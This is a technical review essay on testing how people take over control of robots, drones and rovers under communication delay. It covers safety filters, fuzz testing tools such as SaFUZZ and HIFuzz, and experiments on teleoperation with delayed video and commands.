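The method would allow fewer trials where a failure could damage only the robot itself. This is nearly the case for its first planned application, an arm on a stationary lander with no astronauts nearby. Fewer trials are reasonable for that mission, but the results would not automatically apply to a rover working beside a crew. The paper calls for recertification when people or other vehicles enter the workspace.

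It also reports a lesson from the International Space Station, where software called MAC automates some of the robotic arms' work. MAC needs frequent approvals from an operator, which increased the risk of complacency, and its layers of scripts made it hard for users to tell how and when to intervene after a failure. The paper also says that designers should prevent any state in which neither the human nor the software is in control. This is a good requirement for a handover, but the trial plan counts tasks, combinations of tasks and decision branches, and has no separate category for handovers.

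For crewed missions, the main problem is that simulators often reproduce the wrong things. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed facilities that NASA-sponsored researchers use to study crew performance. Most reproduce physical conditions such as isolation and confinement, and few simulate complex operations. The space station training facility is an exception because it has realistic flight-control software. Of the 12 research sites that imitate conditions in space, four list distance from Earth among the hazards they test, and one of these specifies a 20-minute delay. The survey did not cover virtual reality.

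Even a study with real astronauts and a deliberate communication delay can fail to test how operators work with outdated information. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers delayed communication between the space station and the ground. Mission managers were worried about safety, so the researchers had to negotiate which tasks to include. Telemetry, the data the station sends about its own condition, also kept arriving in real time, so the ground team had current information about the station despite the delayed conversation. A rover driver has to work with delayed data about the rover.

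Wu and colleagues also discuss Wolfle's 1946 warning that skills learned on a training device may not transfer to real equipment, even if the device resembles it. Whether the device requires the same mental processes matters more. By that standard, a plain screen that delays the right signals may be better for testing a takeover than a perfect replica of a control room with live data.

Their analysis of a real failure gives an idea of what such a test would have to include. In December 2013, a cooling loop on the space station became too cold and its pump shut down. Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than 30 in the next half hour. Too little cooling could let equipment overheat, while too much could freeze and rupture a heat exchanger and let toxic ammonia into the cabin. Controllers on the ground told the crew to carry on with their normal work and handled most of the response.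 If messages took 20 minutes each way, the crew would have to take over, and instructions from the ground would arrive after the crew had changed the settings.

| Work | What it reports | People | Delay | Handover of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (Aerospace Corporation) | Tests of satellite pointing, including a flight | Described, no test reported | Not tested | Described, no test reported |
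| Hobbs and colleagues (STARS) | Tests of satellite software and a prototype interface | Joystick demonstration; operator study planned | Not tested | Override available, no test with operators reported |
| *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* | A plan for future tests | Operators in the early phases | Real lunar delay | Approvals and remote stop planned; no separate trial category |
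| Wu and colleagues | A survey of facilities | Crews take part in research missions | Distance from Earth at 4 of 12 research sites | Not a survey category |

None of these works reports a test that combines a real operator, an outdated picture and a takeover at an arbitrary moment. Such tests may still exist, because companies and space agencies don't publish everything they do. Flight controllers, for instance, check MAC's scripts in a detailed simulator of the space station before using them. Fuzz tests of drones cover part of this combination by sending commands at awkward moments. But a tester could complete every published procedure without testing a late takeover.

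### A filter for unsafe commands

The best response to this gap is to make the robot safe whatever the operator does. One way to do this is runtime assurance, in which an onboard filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out and either passes it on or changes it. Safeguarded teleoperation of ground robots works on the same principle. Hobbs and colleagues at STARS point out that the filter can accept commands from any source, including a neural network, a conventional program or a person.

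Engineers first write each safety limit as a function *h* of the robot's state *x*, chosen so that *h*(*x*) is zero or more whenever the robot is within the limit. A switching filter predicts where a command would lead. If the robot would leave the safe region, the filter switches to a tested backup, such as stopping. An optimising filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one it received. In symbols, it chooses *u* to minimise

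‖*u*ᵈ − *u*‖²,

where *u*ᵈ is the desired command, subject to

*dh/dt* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

for every limit. Here *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The condition lets the robot approach a limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

Take a rover that must stay at least half a metre from a rock. If *d* is its distance from the rock in metres, then *h = d* − 0.5. Let *α*(*h*) be 0.2*h*. When the rover drives straight at the rock with speed *v*, *h* shrinks at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes

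*v* ≤ 0.2(*d* − 0.5).

The filter lets the rover drive at 0.2 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres from the rock. It cuts this limit to 0.1 at one metre and to zero at half a metre. These limits apply even if the driver's command is ten seconds old, because the filter uses the rover's current distance from the rock.

A filter on the robot's commands deals with much of the danger from late commands. The rover that would have travelled 1.4 metres before obeying a stop command now slows down without waiting for it. If the filter comes after the point where human and software commands are blended, it also catches the case in which a command to steer left and a command to steer right average out to driving into a rock. One of the STARS limits requires that a satellite that loses its thrusters will not drift into another spacecraft, and the same property would help if the operator's link failed.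 A filter also has a big advantage over a simulated operator, because testers don't need to predict the operator's mistakes.

There is some evidence that these filters work in practice. In a demonstration at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people used a joystick to turn a test platform, and the filter kept the platform's sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. Most of the filters the STARS team tested ran in less than 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for spacecraft. The Aerospace Corporation's satellite framework also includes such filters, but Hobbs and colleagues left analysis of their performance to a later paper.

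The guarantee is only as good as the sensors and the list of limits. A filter can't avoid a rock that the rover hasn't detected. It also matters which commands the filter can change. According to the Aerospace Corporation's framework, a filter that receives only waypoints cannot directly enforce limits on things like speed or torque, and tends to intervene unnecessarily.

### When safety depends on who is in control

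A deeper problem arises when the right action depends on who has control. The filter's output depends only on the state *x* and the desired command *u*ᵈ, so when both are the same, it must respond the same way whoever has control.

Suppose a rover is parked at a lunar outpost with clear ground ahead, and the driver on Earth, who is in control, orders it to move. In a second case, an astronaut took control a few seconds ago to clear a stone from under a wheel, and the same order arrives because the driver sent it before knowing about the takeover. If the rover's sensors cannot detect the astronaut's hand, the filter gets identical inputs in both cases. It will either let the rover move in both, which could injure the astronaut, or block both orders, including the safe one in the first case.

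Designers should include the current holder of control in *x*, so that the rover rejects commands from Earth while the astronaut is in charge. This solves the example, but it depends on the handover working, and the filter still has no information about who the driver *believes* is in control. With 3 seconds of delay each way and 1 second to decide, any command that arrives in the first 7 seconds after a handover may be based on the driver's old belief. The opposite mistake is also possible. The astronaut may hand control back and walk away while the driver, who has not yet heard, sends nothing. This is safe if the rover is parked, but if it is sliding slowly down a slope, somebody may need to act.

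A filter also enforces only the limits that someone has given it. The airline captain whose aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet had chosen that limit, and the autopilot dropped it when changing mode. A filter that prevented collisions with the ground would have allowed the climb. To stop it, the filter would have needed its own record of the chosen height and a rule for when the captain's next command replaced it. Deciding on that rule means solving the same problem of modes and authority that caused the error.

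The operator's control over the filter can also let unsafe motion through. In STARS, a supervisor can switch a limit off or change its priority. If an operator switches off the minimum-distance limit while two satellites are far apart, a delayed command could take effect when they are close. An ordinary check on motion would not catch this command because it changes the filter's rules rather than the satellite's motion. Testers should therefore also send badly timed settings changes and check whether override commands still pass through the filter.

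A filter may also change how its users behave. In STARS, neural networks trained with a filter came to depend on it in risky situations unless the training penalised them for triggering it. Human drivers might do the same, driving faster because they expect the rover to stop itself. The complacency reported with MAC makes this plausible, but only a test with human drivers could show whether it happens and how they cope when a takeover leaves them without the protection they expected.

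## Automated tests of human intervention, and their check with real pilots

A command filter does not fix a faulty handover, so testers still have to look for moments when a takeover goes wrong. They can use fuzz tests, which vary inputs, states and timing widely to find failures. A team can run thousands of these tests unattended with a simulated operator, but that operator needs a rule for choosing which command to send and when.

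### Steering a virtual person towards an accident

Choosing actions at random is simple, but most random runs end without incident. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search algorithm that picks the actions, scores each run by how close it came to an accident, and tries more variations on the runs that came closest.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this method on a prototype of a system that warns pilots of a coming collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their score also favoured probable events, because almost any two aircraft can collide if one pilot behaves strangely enough. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters. The encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble, so this rate is not an estimate of the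 risk in ordinary flight.

Several of the 18 cases depended on the pilot's delay. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted. The advice was then out of date, and the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, but their reaction times were fixed.

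*Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) applies the same method on the ground, with a virtual factory worker near a moving robot arm. The engineers deliberately put three flaws into the safety equipment, such as a missing piece of fence. The worker made eight movements in a row, each chosen from 30 options, which allows about 656 billion sequences. In ten searches of up to 200 attempts each, random movement exposed the three hazards 3, 3 and 8 times. Two versions of the guided search exposed each hazard 8 to 10 times. The virtual person's actions could also include operator commands, but this demonstration used only body movements.

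Guidance does not always help this much. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, varied the order of a worker's tasks, the worker's walking speed and where the worker put down a part. Of 4,096 possible orders, only 266 were feasible, since nobody can put down a part before picking it up. With 500 simulation runs, the best guided search found an average of 34 hazardous orders, and random search found 26.7. With 300 runs, the two did about equally well. Huck and colleagues also warn that real hazards may never appear if the virtual worker is too simple. Theirs, for example, could not stray from the planned walking path.

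A guided search uses near misses to choose its next tests. An arm that passes 5 centimetres from a worker is closer to an accident than one that passes at 20, so the algorithm can favour tests like the first. Many handover faults produce no such gradual scores. The robot either accepts the pilot's command or ignores it, and a command that just misses the moment that triggers the fault scores no better than one that misses it by a minute. For these faults, it makes more sense to try many different moments.

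### How SaFUZZ builds a test

The program SaFUZZ does this for small drones. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tried it on Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their research group had been developing for eight years.

Two layers of software fly each of these drones. The lower layer is a flight controller, here the open-source autopilot PX4, which keeps the drone in the air. The upper layer is an application that runs the mission through states such as taking off, flying to a waypoint, hovering and landing. A pilot with a handheld transmitter can take over by changing PX4's mode. In offboard mode, PX4 follows the application's commands. In position control, the pilot steers, and the drone hovers when the pilot lets go of the sticks. In stabilised mode, PX4 keeps the drone level but does not hold its position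 or height. When the pilot takes over, the application has to detect the mode change and stop flying the mission.

Testing begins with a hazard analysis. One researcher drew a tree of possible failures, guided by common errors in published incidents. It has four main branches:

- The drone fails to make a change of state or mode.
- An automatic safety response, such as returning home when the battery is low, fails.
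- The pilot makes a mistake, such as having the throttle in a dangerous position at a takeover.
- Features that work separately interfere with each other.

The team then writes a specification, a file listing the flight states to test, the commands to send, the range of delays before sending them, and conditions such as wind and GPS quality. It also lists which modes can occur in which states, so that the program skips impossible combinations. The published example uses three delay ranges of 50 to 200, 200 to 600, and 600 to 1,200 milliseconds.

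Next, the team plans a flight that takes the drone through the chosen states. During the simulated flight, SaFUZZ waits until the drone first enters the right combination of state and mode. After a random delay, it sends the command in the form that a pilot's transmitter would produce. The delay determines how far into the manoeuvre the command arrives and is unrelated to the radio link.

The oracle problem arises here too. Checking whether the drone completed its route would give the wrong answer, because a drone should leave its route and hover when the pilot switches to position control. If it completes the mission after that command, it has ignored its pilot. SaFUZZ uses a decision tree, a series of questions about the flight record that ends in one of three verdicts. A run passes if the drone did everything it should have done after the command, and fails if it did not. It is invalid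 if the drone never reached the chosen state, or if the delay was so long that the command arrived in a different state. The tree took about six hours to build and another hour or two to correct.

SaFUZZ then groups similar failed runs. It picks the most and least typical runs from each group and performs new tests around each, covering the possible combinations of conditions at several delays. It records in a table which combinations fail, then uses the table to find the smallest sets of conditions that lead to failure. It draws these sets as a diagram called a fault tree, which the engineers use to look for the cause.

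### A takeover that fails in the first few seconds

One of these fault trees concerns a pilot who switches to position control while the drone is taking off. SaFUZZ made 20 runs in each of three ranges of delay:

| Delay before the switch | Runs that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–1 second | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 1–5 seconds | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| 5–10 seconds | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The cause, which the developers had not known, was the mode PX4 was in when the command arrived. A takeoff starts in stabilised mode and changes to offboard mode partway through. Every switch to position control during the stabilised part failed, and every switch during the offboard part worked.

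If the testers had always waited five seconds before sending the command, perhaps to let the drone settle, all 20 runs would have succeeded. Another 20,000 would have succeeded too, provided the drone had always changed to offboard mode by then, because the fault no longer exists in that mode. By the 3/*n* rule, the testers could have said with confidence that the switch almost never fails after five seconds. But they would have had no evidence about the first five seconds, when a pilot may most urgently want to stop the drone.

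The 65% gives a rough idea of when the danger ends. If SaFUZZ drew its delays evenly between 1 and 5 seconds, and the mode always changed at the same time *T*, the share of failures in that range would be

(*T* − 1) / 4.

Setting this equal to 0.65 gives *T* = 3.6 seconds, though with only 20 runs, any value from about 2.6 to 4.4 seconds would fit the data. If *T* is 3.6 seconds, a tester who always waited five seconds before sending the command would never find the fault. A tester who sent it at random moments during the first ten seconds would hit the fault in about 36% of runs, and would need only seven runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

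Even a fuzz test could miss most occurrences of this fault. The specification that covered manual takeovers produced 3,600 runs, of which only 10 failed, a surprisingly low number for a fault that appears every time in the first second. An even spread across the specification's five flight states and four kinds of pilot input would have included about 180 switches to position control during takeoff. The likely explanation is that the specification, as published, pairs the takeoff state with offboard mode. If SaFUZZ started its timer only when both conditions held, most of the commands would have arrived after the dangerous period had ended. A sensible-looking rule for avoiding impossible combinations would then have hidden most of the failures, because the engineers who wrote it did not know that takeoff begins in another mode.

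### What the other runs found

Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, or about 80 seconds per test. Besides the specification for manual takeovers, another specification covered commands to hover, land or return home, including under disturbances such as GPS noise. A further one combined pilot commands with a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. Seventy-seven tests failed, and these failures were grouped into 11 distinct cases.

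The system's lead architect reviewed the 11 cases with one of the researchers. Seven were real faults in how the drone changed states or modes, one was a fault in PX4, and three were false alarms. For example, PX4 treats its automatic hover as position control, which the decision tree had not allowed for. Three false alarms in 11 is tolerable when each takes a short discussion to settle, and the team corrected the tree afterwards.

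One of the real faults came from outdated data inside the drone. When someone reactivated offboard mode while the drone was landing, the application resumed with an old target position, and the drone jerked between landing and flying. This fault did not require a radio delay, so a handover can make a drone act on old data even when the pilot's information is current.

To see whether ordinary testing would have found the same faults, the team ran SaFUZZ in July 2025 on a frozen copy of Drone Response from January 2024. In the 18 months between, the developers spent thousands of hours on simulation and made hundreds of real flights, without knowing SaFUZZ's results. They found one of the eight real faults, a command to land that the drone ignored while hovering.

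This is good evidence that ordinary testing misses badly timed takeovers, although the comparison has some weaknesses. The same research group built the drone system, SaFUZZ and the decision tree. The researchers checked which faults the developers had discovered by searching the project's records for names of states and modes and then asking the architect, so they could have missed a fault that someone noticed but never wrote down. They did not compare SaFUZZ with any other automated method. A simpler program that sent random commands at random moments might have found many of the same faults.

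### Trying the faults on a real drone

The team tested six of the faults at a flying field. It left out the fault caused by GPS noise, which it could not easily reproduce outdoors, and the PX4 fault, because landing in stabilised mode could have caused a crash.

| Fault in simulation | Behaviour of the real drone |
|---|---|
| Ignores a command to land while hovering | Began to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
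| Ignores a switch to position control during takeoff | Ignored it and took off |
| Jerks between landing and flying when offboard mode resumes | Did the same and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it |
| Ignores a command to return home during takeoff | Ignored it |
| Ignores position control while returning after crossing the geofence | Obeyed |
| Ignores position control after a geofence warning | Obeyed at once |

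Four of the six faults found in simulation also occurred in the field. The other two both involved the geofence, which suggests that the simulator modelled it badly. In the field, the drone often registered a breach earlier than expected and responded inconsistently, so the absence of these two faults does not show that the real geofence was safer.

In these flights, a colleague watched the drone's state on a computer and told the real pilot to flip the switch when the drone reached the target state. For the takeoff fault, the message and the pilot's reaction presumably took less time than the drone spent in stabilised mode. If the two people had been slower, the pilot would have flipped the switch too late, the drone would have followed the command, and the team might have attributed the fault to the simulator.

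### The 734-foot flight

SaFUZZ grew out of an earlier project on the same drones, in which real people played a larger part. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the accident that prompted that earlier work. During a test flight in spring 2023, a drone reached its geofence. The pilot had not set what it should do there, and it switched to stabilised mode. The throttle stick, which had no effect while the software was flying, now controlled the climb, and the pilot had left it just above neutral. The drone flew north and rose to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot lost track of where it was going and was slow to step in.

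The pilot made several mistakes, but Chambers and colleagues think it would be "very shortsighted" to blame the pilot for such accidents. The design made one of the mistakes likely, because PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before takeoff but in the middle for a safe takeover. The pilot therefore had to move the stick during takeoff, often while watching several drones. Pilots almost always remembered to do this, but frequently left the stick slightly off centre.

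A simulated operator could have tried every throttle position and found the dangerous ones, but it would not have shown why the stick was in the wrong place. The team might then have added a reminder to the checklist. The pilots' accounts showed that a reminder would not help, because they already remembered to position the stick but were too busy to do it precisely. The team instead changed the software so that the drone could take off with the throttle in the middle, and designed an alert for a stick left out of place.

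### From 160,524 possibilities to 29 tests with people

HIFuzz has three levels of testing. In the first, software takes the pilot's place in a simulator. In the second, a person flies the simulated drone with a real transmitter. The third uses real drones in the field, after a safety review.

The team combined the drone's modes and flight states with throttle positions, wind, geofence settings and pilot actions. This gave about 160,524 configurations, not counting differences in exactly when the pilot acts. Software ran 700 tests, equal to less than half a percent of that number. As in SaFUZZ, a program then grouped similar flights, producing nine groups. The researchers picked 29 tests for people, taking a typical abnormal flight from each group that had one and adding unusual cases from the edges of the groups.

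Four researchers reviewed the 29 flights. At first, they agreed that nine were problematic and eight were acceptable, but disagreed about the other 12. They eventually judged 19 problematic. The selection deliberately favoured abnormal flights, so this does not mean that two-thirds of takeovers go wrong. SaFUZZ's decision tree avoids disagreements between reviewers by applying rules set in advance.

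In three of the tests, the pilot used the kill switch, which is meant to stop the motors in an emergency. In one, the drone landed immediately, as the researchers wanted. In another, it flew back to its starting point. In the third, the pilot and the software competed for control of the drone until it crashed. The return flight did no damage, but the reviewers still counted it as problematic because the drone had not done what the pilot expected. This seems right, since a pilot might press the kill switch because someone is close to the propellers, and would not want the drone to fly back.

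Chambers and colleagues use the term "tug-of-war" for cases where the application does not detect that the pilot has intervened and keeps sending its own commands. The design calls for traded control, but the pilot and the software are then both sending commands at once. The pilot sees the drone respond strangely and may push harder, which makes the conflict worse. The team had not anticipated this problem, but recorded seven cases in which the software ignored the pilot's input, more than in any other category.

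A takeover can also go badly when the drone responds correctly to the pilot's commands. In one test, the pilot switched from offboard to stabilised mode while the simulated drone was moving upwards. Stabilised mode does not hold height, so the drone kept climbing and reached a height of 377 metres, more than 550 metres away, before the other researcher commanded it to land. The same change would probably have been much less dramatic if the drone had been hovering. The researchers suggested moving stabilised mode to a less prominent switch on the transmitter and adding a monitor to detect when a drone is flying off.

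### One takeoff in seven

Some faults appear only in the field, but by the time of publication the team had run only one HIFuzz test there, which confirmed that a repair worked. This caution is understandable. In the abstract of the talk *Truth or Dare*, Cleland-Huang points out that fuzz tests in the field take a lot of time, and that effective ones are bound to make some drones crash or fly away.

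For several months, roughly one in seven of Drone Response's real takeoffs went wrong, apparently at random, while simulated takeoffs never did. If each takeoff has a one-in-seven chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of *n* good ones in a row is (6/7)ⁿ. This is 86% for a single takeoff, so one successful field test is little evidence that the fault is absent. For 20 takeoffs it is 4.6%. A team therefore needs about 20 takeoffs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and about 20 good ones after a repair to be reasonably sure that the repair worked.

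If the simulator had reproduced the fault at the same rate, the chance of missing it in 100 takeoffs would have been about two in ten million, so something in the simulator must have differed from the real drone, and more simulation would not have helped. Chambers and colleagues mention that race conditions, faults that depend on which of two nearly simultaneous events happens first, may appear only in the real world. Small timing differences between real and simulated hardware could easily change that order. The order could also change when a pilot's command arrives close to a mode change, so even a very thorough search in simulation can miss a dangerous moment.

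Newer tools make simulated tests easier to write but do not solve this problem. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) uses AI agents to look for flaws in PX4 and in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. One agent proposes a flaw, and another writes a test for it using commands that a human operator could send from a ground station. This could save much of the work that goes into a SaFUZZ specification. But the system discards any proposed flaw that the simulator cannot check, so it would probably have discarded the cause of the takeoff fault even if an agent had proposed it.

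### Real pilots acting on cue

HIFuzz used real people, but they could not choose when to intervene. Two members of the research team carried out all 29 tests. One set up each flight, and the other acted as pilot, following a phone app that gave advance notice of each action and then signaled when to perform it. The team needed the app because many of the states under test are internal to the software, and a pilot watching the drone cannot tell when they begin.

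These tests can show how a trained pilot copes after a takeover, which pilots were asked about in the app after each flight. They don't show whether a pilot would have noticed the problem, how long the decision would have taken, or whether the pilot would have chosen a different command. A pilot who knows that a takeover is coming also has a hand on the right switch. Two people who helped develop the tests probably understand the drone's modes much better than a firefighter who flies it twice a month. All the results come from one drone system, although the team worked out in theory how the method could apply to others, including a self-driving car.

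Neither project tested commands from a pilot with an outdated view of the drone. In the simulator, the software that plays the pilot reacts to the drone's actual state, and in the field the pilot stood watching the drone. SaFUZZ also counts a run as invalid if a command arrives after the drone has moved on to another state. On a slow link this is normal and often dangerous, so SaFUZZ discards some of the cases that matter most for a distant operator. It can send the same command in the later state as a separate test, but the decision tree then checks whether the drone obeyed, and obeying a command based on an outdated view may be wrong.

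Adding a radio delay to the existing tests would not be enough. In the takeoff example, suppose the link takes 3 seconds each way and the operator takes 1 second to decide. If the operator reacts to seeing the drone begin its takeoff, the command arrives 7 seconds after the takeoff began. By then the fault has gone, so a test of this reaction would never find it. But an operator might also switch to position control two seconds after ordering the takeoff, having remembered that a colleague is still standing beside the drone. Both commands take 3 seconds to arrive, so the switch reaches the drone two seconds into the takeoff, and the drone ignores it.

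A better test would track the operator's outdated view alongside the drone's actual state, and vary both when a command arrives and the event that prompted it. SaFUZZ could do this in software with fairly small changes. Tests with people would have to give up control of the timing, because the operator has to decide when to act. HIFuzz describes a planned step in this direction, in which people would interact more freely with the simulated drone and deal with a wider range of emergencies. Two years later, SaFUZZ instead automated more of the testing, and its field pilots still waited for a colleague to tell them when to switch.

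## Experiments with people controlling robots under delay

Since the 1960s, researchers have also studied operators who decide for themselves when to act, unlike the HIFuzz pilots. Most of these experiments add an artificial delay and compare how the same people perform with and without it.

### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell had people grasp a small block with a remote hand that responded up to 3.2 seconds late. Ferrell's *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) reported later experiments in which most operators settled on the same strategy without instruction. They made a short movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one.

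This strategy makes the length of a task easy to predict. If a task takes *T*₀ seconds without delay and the operator has to stop *N* times to see the result, then with a delay of *d* seconds it takes roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *Nd*.

A 20-second task with six waits would take about 41 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Ferrell's remote hand could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested a mechanical arm that copied the movements of the operator's whole arm and hand. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Like Ferrell's operators, they moved and then waited, and their times rose linearly with the number of waits. Delay affected the final positioning most, because that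 step needed the most precision. Black chose short tasks because long ones had tired people in preliminary tests, though real repairs may well be long.

Moving and waiting works for a block on a table because the block stays still while the operator waits. A drone in the wind, a moving car or a rover sliding down a slope keeps moving during the wait. Stopping the vehicle first would solve this, but a sliding rover can't stop, and a car that stops in fast traffic may cause an accident.

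Some experimenters have prevented participants from using a move-and-pause strategy. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Some began to move and pause in early trials, so the researchers imposed a pace and a time limit.

In *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) set a minimum speed, which limited how much drivers could slow down. Nine people drove a simulated car around a 622-metre circuit, and a lap counted only if they averaged at least 18 kilometres per hour, which means finishing within about two minutes. One driver was too slow, and the team discarded all 33 of that driver's laps. The other eight were not significantly slower with a 200-millisecond delay than with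 none. They took about 16 seconds longer per lap at 400 milliseconds and 40 seconds longer at 1,000. But the excluded driver may just have been the most cautious, and the others could not slow down as much as they might have wanted to.

Moving and then waiting takes discipline, even when a robot can stop. Pappas, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, asked three expert operators to drive a simulated rescue robot through a cluttered arena. Commands arrived one second late, and the video ran at 2.5 frames per second. The experts tried to stop and wait, but they often misjudged what a command would do and sent more commands to correct the error. The robot swung from side to side and hit things, even in straight corridors.

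Three people controlling a robot under delay averaged 2.8 collisions per run. When software blended its own obstacle avoidance equally with their commands, this fell to 0.25, and the average time fell from 205 to 158 seconds. The blending clearly helped, but 12 runs by three people are too few to show how often opposite steering commands from the person and the software would cancel out and cause an accident.

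### The first few hundred milliseconds

With delays well under a second, operators can keep moving and adjust as they go. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, looked for the delay at which this begins to fail. Ten people steered a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while wearing a cap of 32 electrodes. The researchers delayed the joystick's commands by a fixed amount, from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100.

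Speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Two kinds of signal at the front of the head grew stronger and one further back grew weaker, a pattern that earlier research links to harder mental work. Operators may therefore be working harder before their driving gets worse, and a test that records only speed and accuracy would miss this. The exact thresholds are less certain because they depend on which differences reached significance with ten people. Chen and colleagues also do not say whether they varied the order of the delays. If everyone went from short delays to long ones, tiredness could account for part of the change.

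The data are too weak to support Chen and colleagues' further conclusion that mental effort reaches its limit at a delay of about 400 milliseconds, which they based on finding no significant difference between 400 and 500. One of the frontal signals rose by about 2 decibels between 100 and 200 milliseconds. For the step from 400 to 500, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.16 decibels to a rise of 1.85, so another rise almost as large is possible.

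Operators in NASA's rover study completed their routes with delays of up to eight seconds by driving more slowly. A universal limit on teleoperation delay, such as a suggested maximum of 400 milliseconds, therefore makes little sense.

Results from surgery also give reason to doubt a single limit on delay. In 2026 the University of Illinois Chicago announced that surgeons had operated safely on cadavers through a robot with a total delay of 378 milliseconds. The robot accounted for 50 milliseconds and the fibre-optic link between Bethesda and Chicago for 28, and the team added 300 to imitate a satellite link. Surgical papers often give 150 milliseconds as the most a surgeon can tolerate, but the project's leader, Stephen Bartlett, calls that figure conjecture.

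The surgeons coped with a longer delay than the one that began to slow Chen's volunteers. Their training and the task probably both helped. A surgeon can pause over a cadaver, which doesn't bleed or breathe, whereas Chen's volunteers were trying to finish quickly. UIC's announcement doesn't give the number of surgeons or compare them with novices, so we can't tell from it how much each factor mattered. Training also has limits, since Pappas's three experts still had collisions.

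### Better controls for a late picture

If delay mainly disrupts continuous steering, one remedy is to let the robot steer. Baker, Bridgwater and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots*, tested this in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset that showed the view from a simulated robot. With one method, they drove the robot using a thumb pad. With the other, they pointed a hand controller at a spot on the floor, and the robot planned a path and drove there by itself. Each person used both methods, first without delay and then with a constant one-second delay.

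Three of the 37 participants stopped because of nausea, leaving 34. Direct control and waypoint control were about equally fast without delay. With delay, waypoint control was significantly faster, and everyone preferred it. Among those who used direct control first, its usability score fell from 87 to 62 out of 100 when the delay began, while the score for waypoints fell only from 87 to 84. A few people preferred using waypoints with the delay to using them without it, because the delay gave them time to think.

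Practice may have hidden some of the delay's effect, because the run without delay always came first. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable, because the researchers varied which one people tried first. However, this comparison probably understates the danger of direct control, because the software stopped the robot before it could drive into an obstacle even under direct control.

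Waypoint control in effect automates moving and waiting, and it has the same weakness when something changes during the drive. Participants could stop the robot at any time by squeezing the controller, but the experiment did not measure how well a late stop worked.

In *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays*, Du, Vann and colleagues (2023) tried to make the delay easier to handle by changing what operators felt. In virtual reality, 41 people used a robot arm to move four cubes past obstacles onto targets. The picture arrived 250 to 1,000 milliseconds late, and a hand controller reproduced the weight of the cubes and the force of any contact. The controller produced these sensations with no delay, with the same delay as the picture, or with a fixed delay of 250 milliseconds.

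People worked faster and placed the cubes more accurately when they felt the contact immediately than when they felt it late, but they were still slower than with no delay. The researchers found no difference between the two kinds of late touch. However, the two kinds were identical whenever the picture was 250 milliseconds late, which made any difference harder to find.

Over a slow link, the operator can feel contact immediately only if their own computer simulates it. If a real object slips from the robot's grip, the operator may keep feeling its weight until the signal reporting the slip arrives. The experiment used a virtual scene, so the simulated touch was presumably always correct.

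Immediate touch also made the picture's delay seem shorter, which Du and colleagues count as a benefit. One person estimated a 750-millisecond delay at 100 milliseconds. A delay that seems shorter may be less frustrating, but underestimating it could be dangerous for someone driving a robot. At one metre per second, an operator who underestimates the delay by 650 milliseconds will expect the robot to stop 65 centimetres short of where it does.

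### Replacing a simulated operator with real ones

Ding and Eskandarian (2026), in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, tested a driving aid first with a simulated operator and then with people. The aid is a small neural network on the car that learns during the drive to correct for forces the distant driver can't feel, such as wind and slopes. An encoding of the signals keeps the delay from making the control loop unstable.

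The simulated operator was a PI controller, one of the simplest rules in engineering. It sets the command *u* from the current error *e* and the sum of past errors:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e dt*.

The error might be the gap between the desired and actual speed, and the two constants *K* set how strongly the controller reacts. The controller drove a simulated full-size car over a link whose delay varied randomly, based on measurements of 4G mobile networks. In a lane change at 60 kilometres per hour, the car strayed 19 centimetres from the lane's centre line with the usual delay of about 60 milliseconds, and 39 centimetres with a delay of 500 milliseconds.

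Ding and Eskandarian point out that this controller cannot capture human prediction, adaptation, reaction delay or nonlinear behaviour. A person who knows about the delay can start turning before a bend, and gets better with practice. A person may also ignore a small error and then turn the wheel sharply. If the simulated operator acted every 20 milliseconds, like the rest of the system, the car travelled 33 centimetres between its decisions, whereas it would travel more than 8 metres during a human reaction time of half a second. A PI controller can therefore react better than a person but plan ahead less well, so its performance represents neither the worst nor the best case for a human operator.

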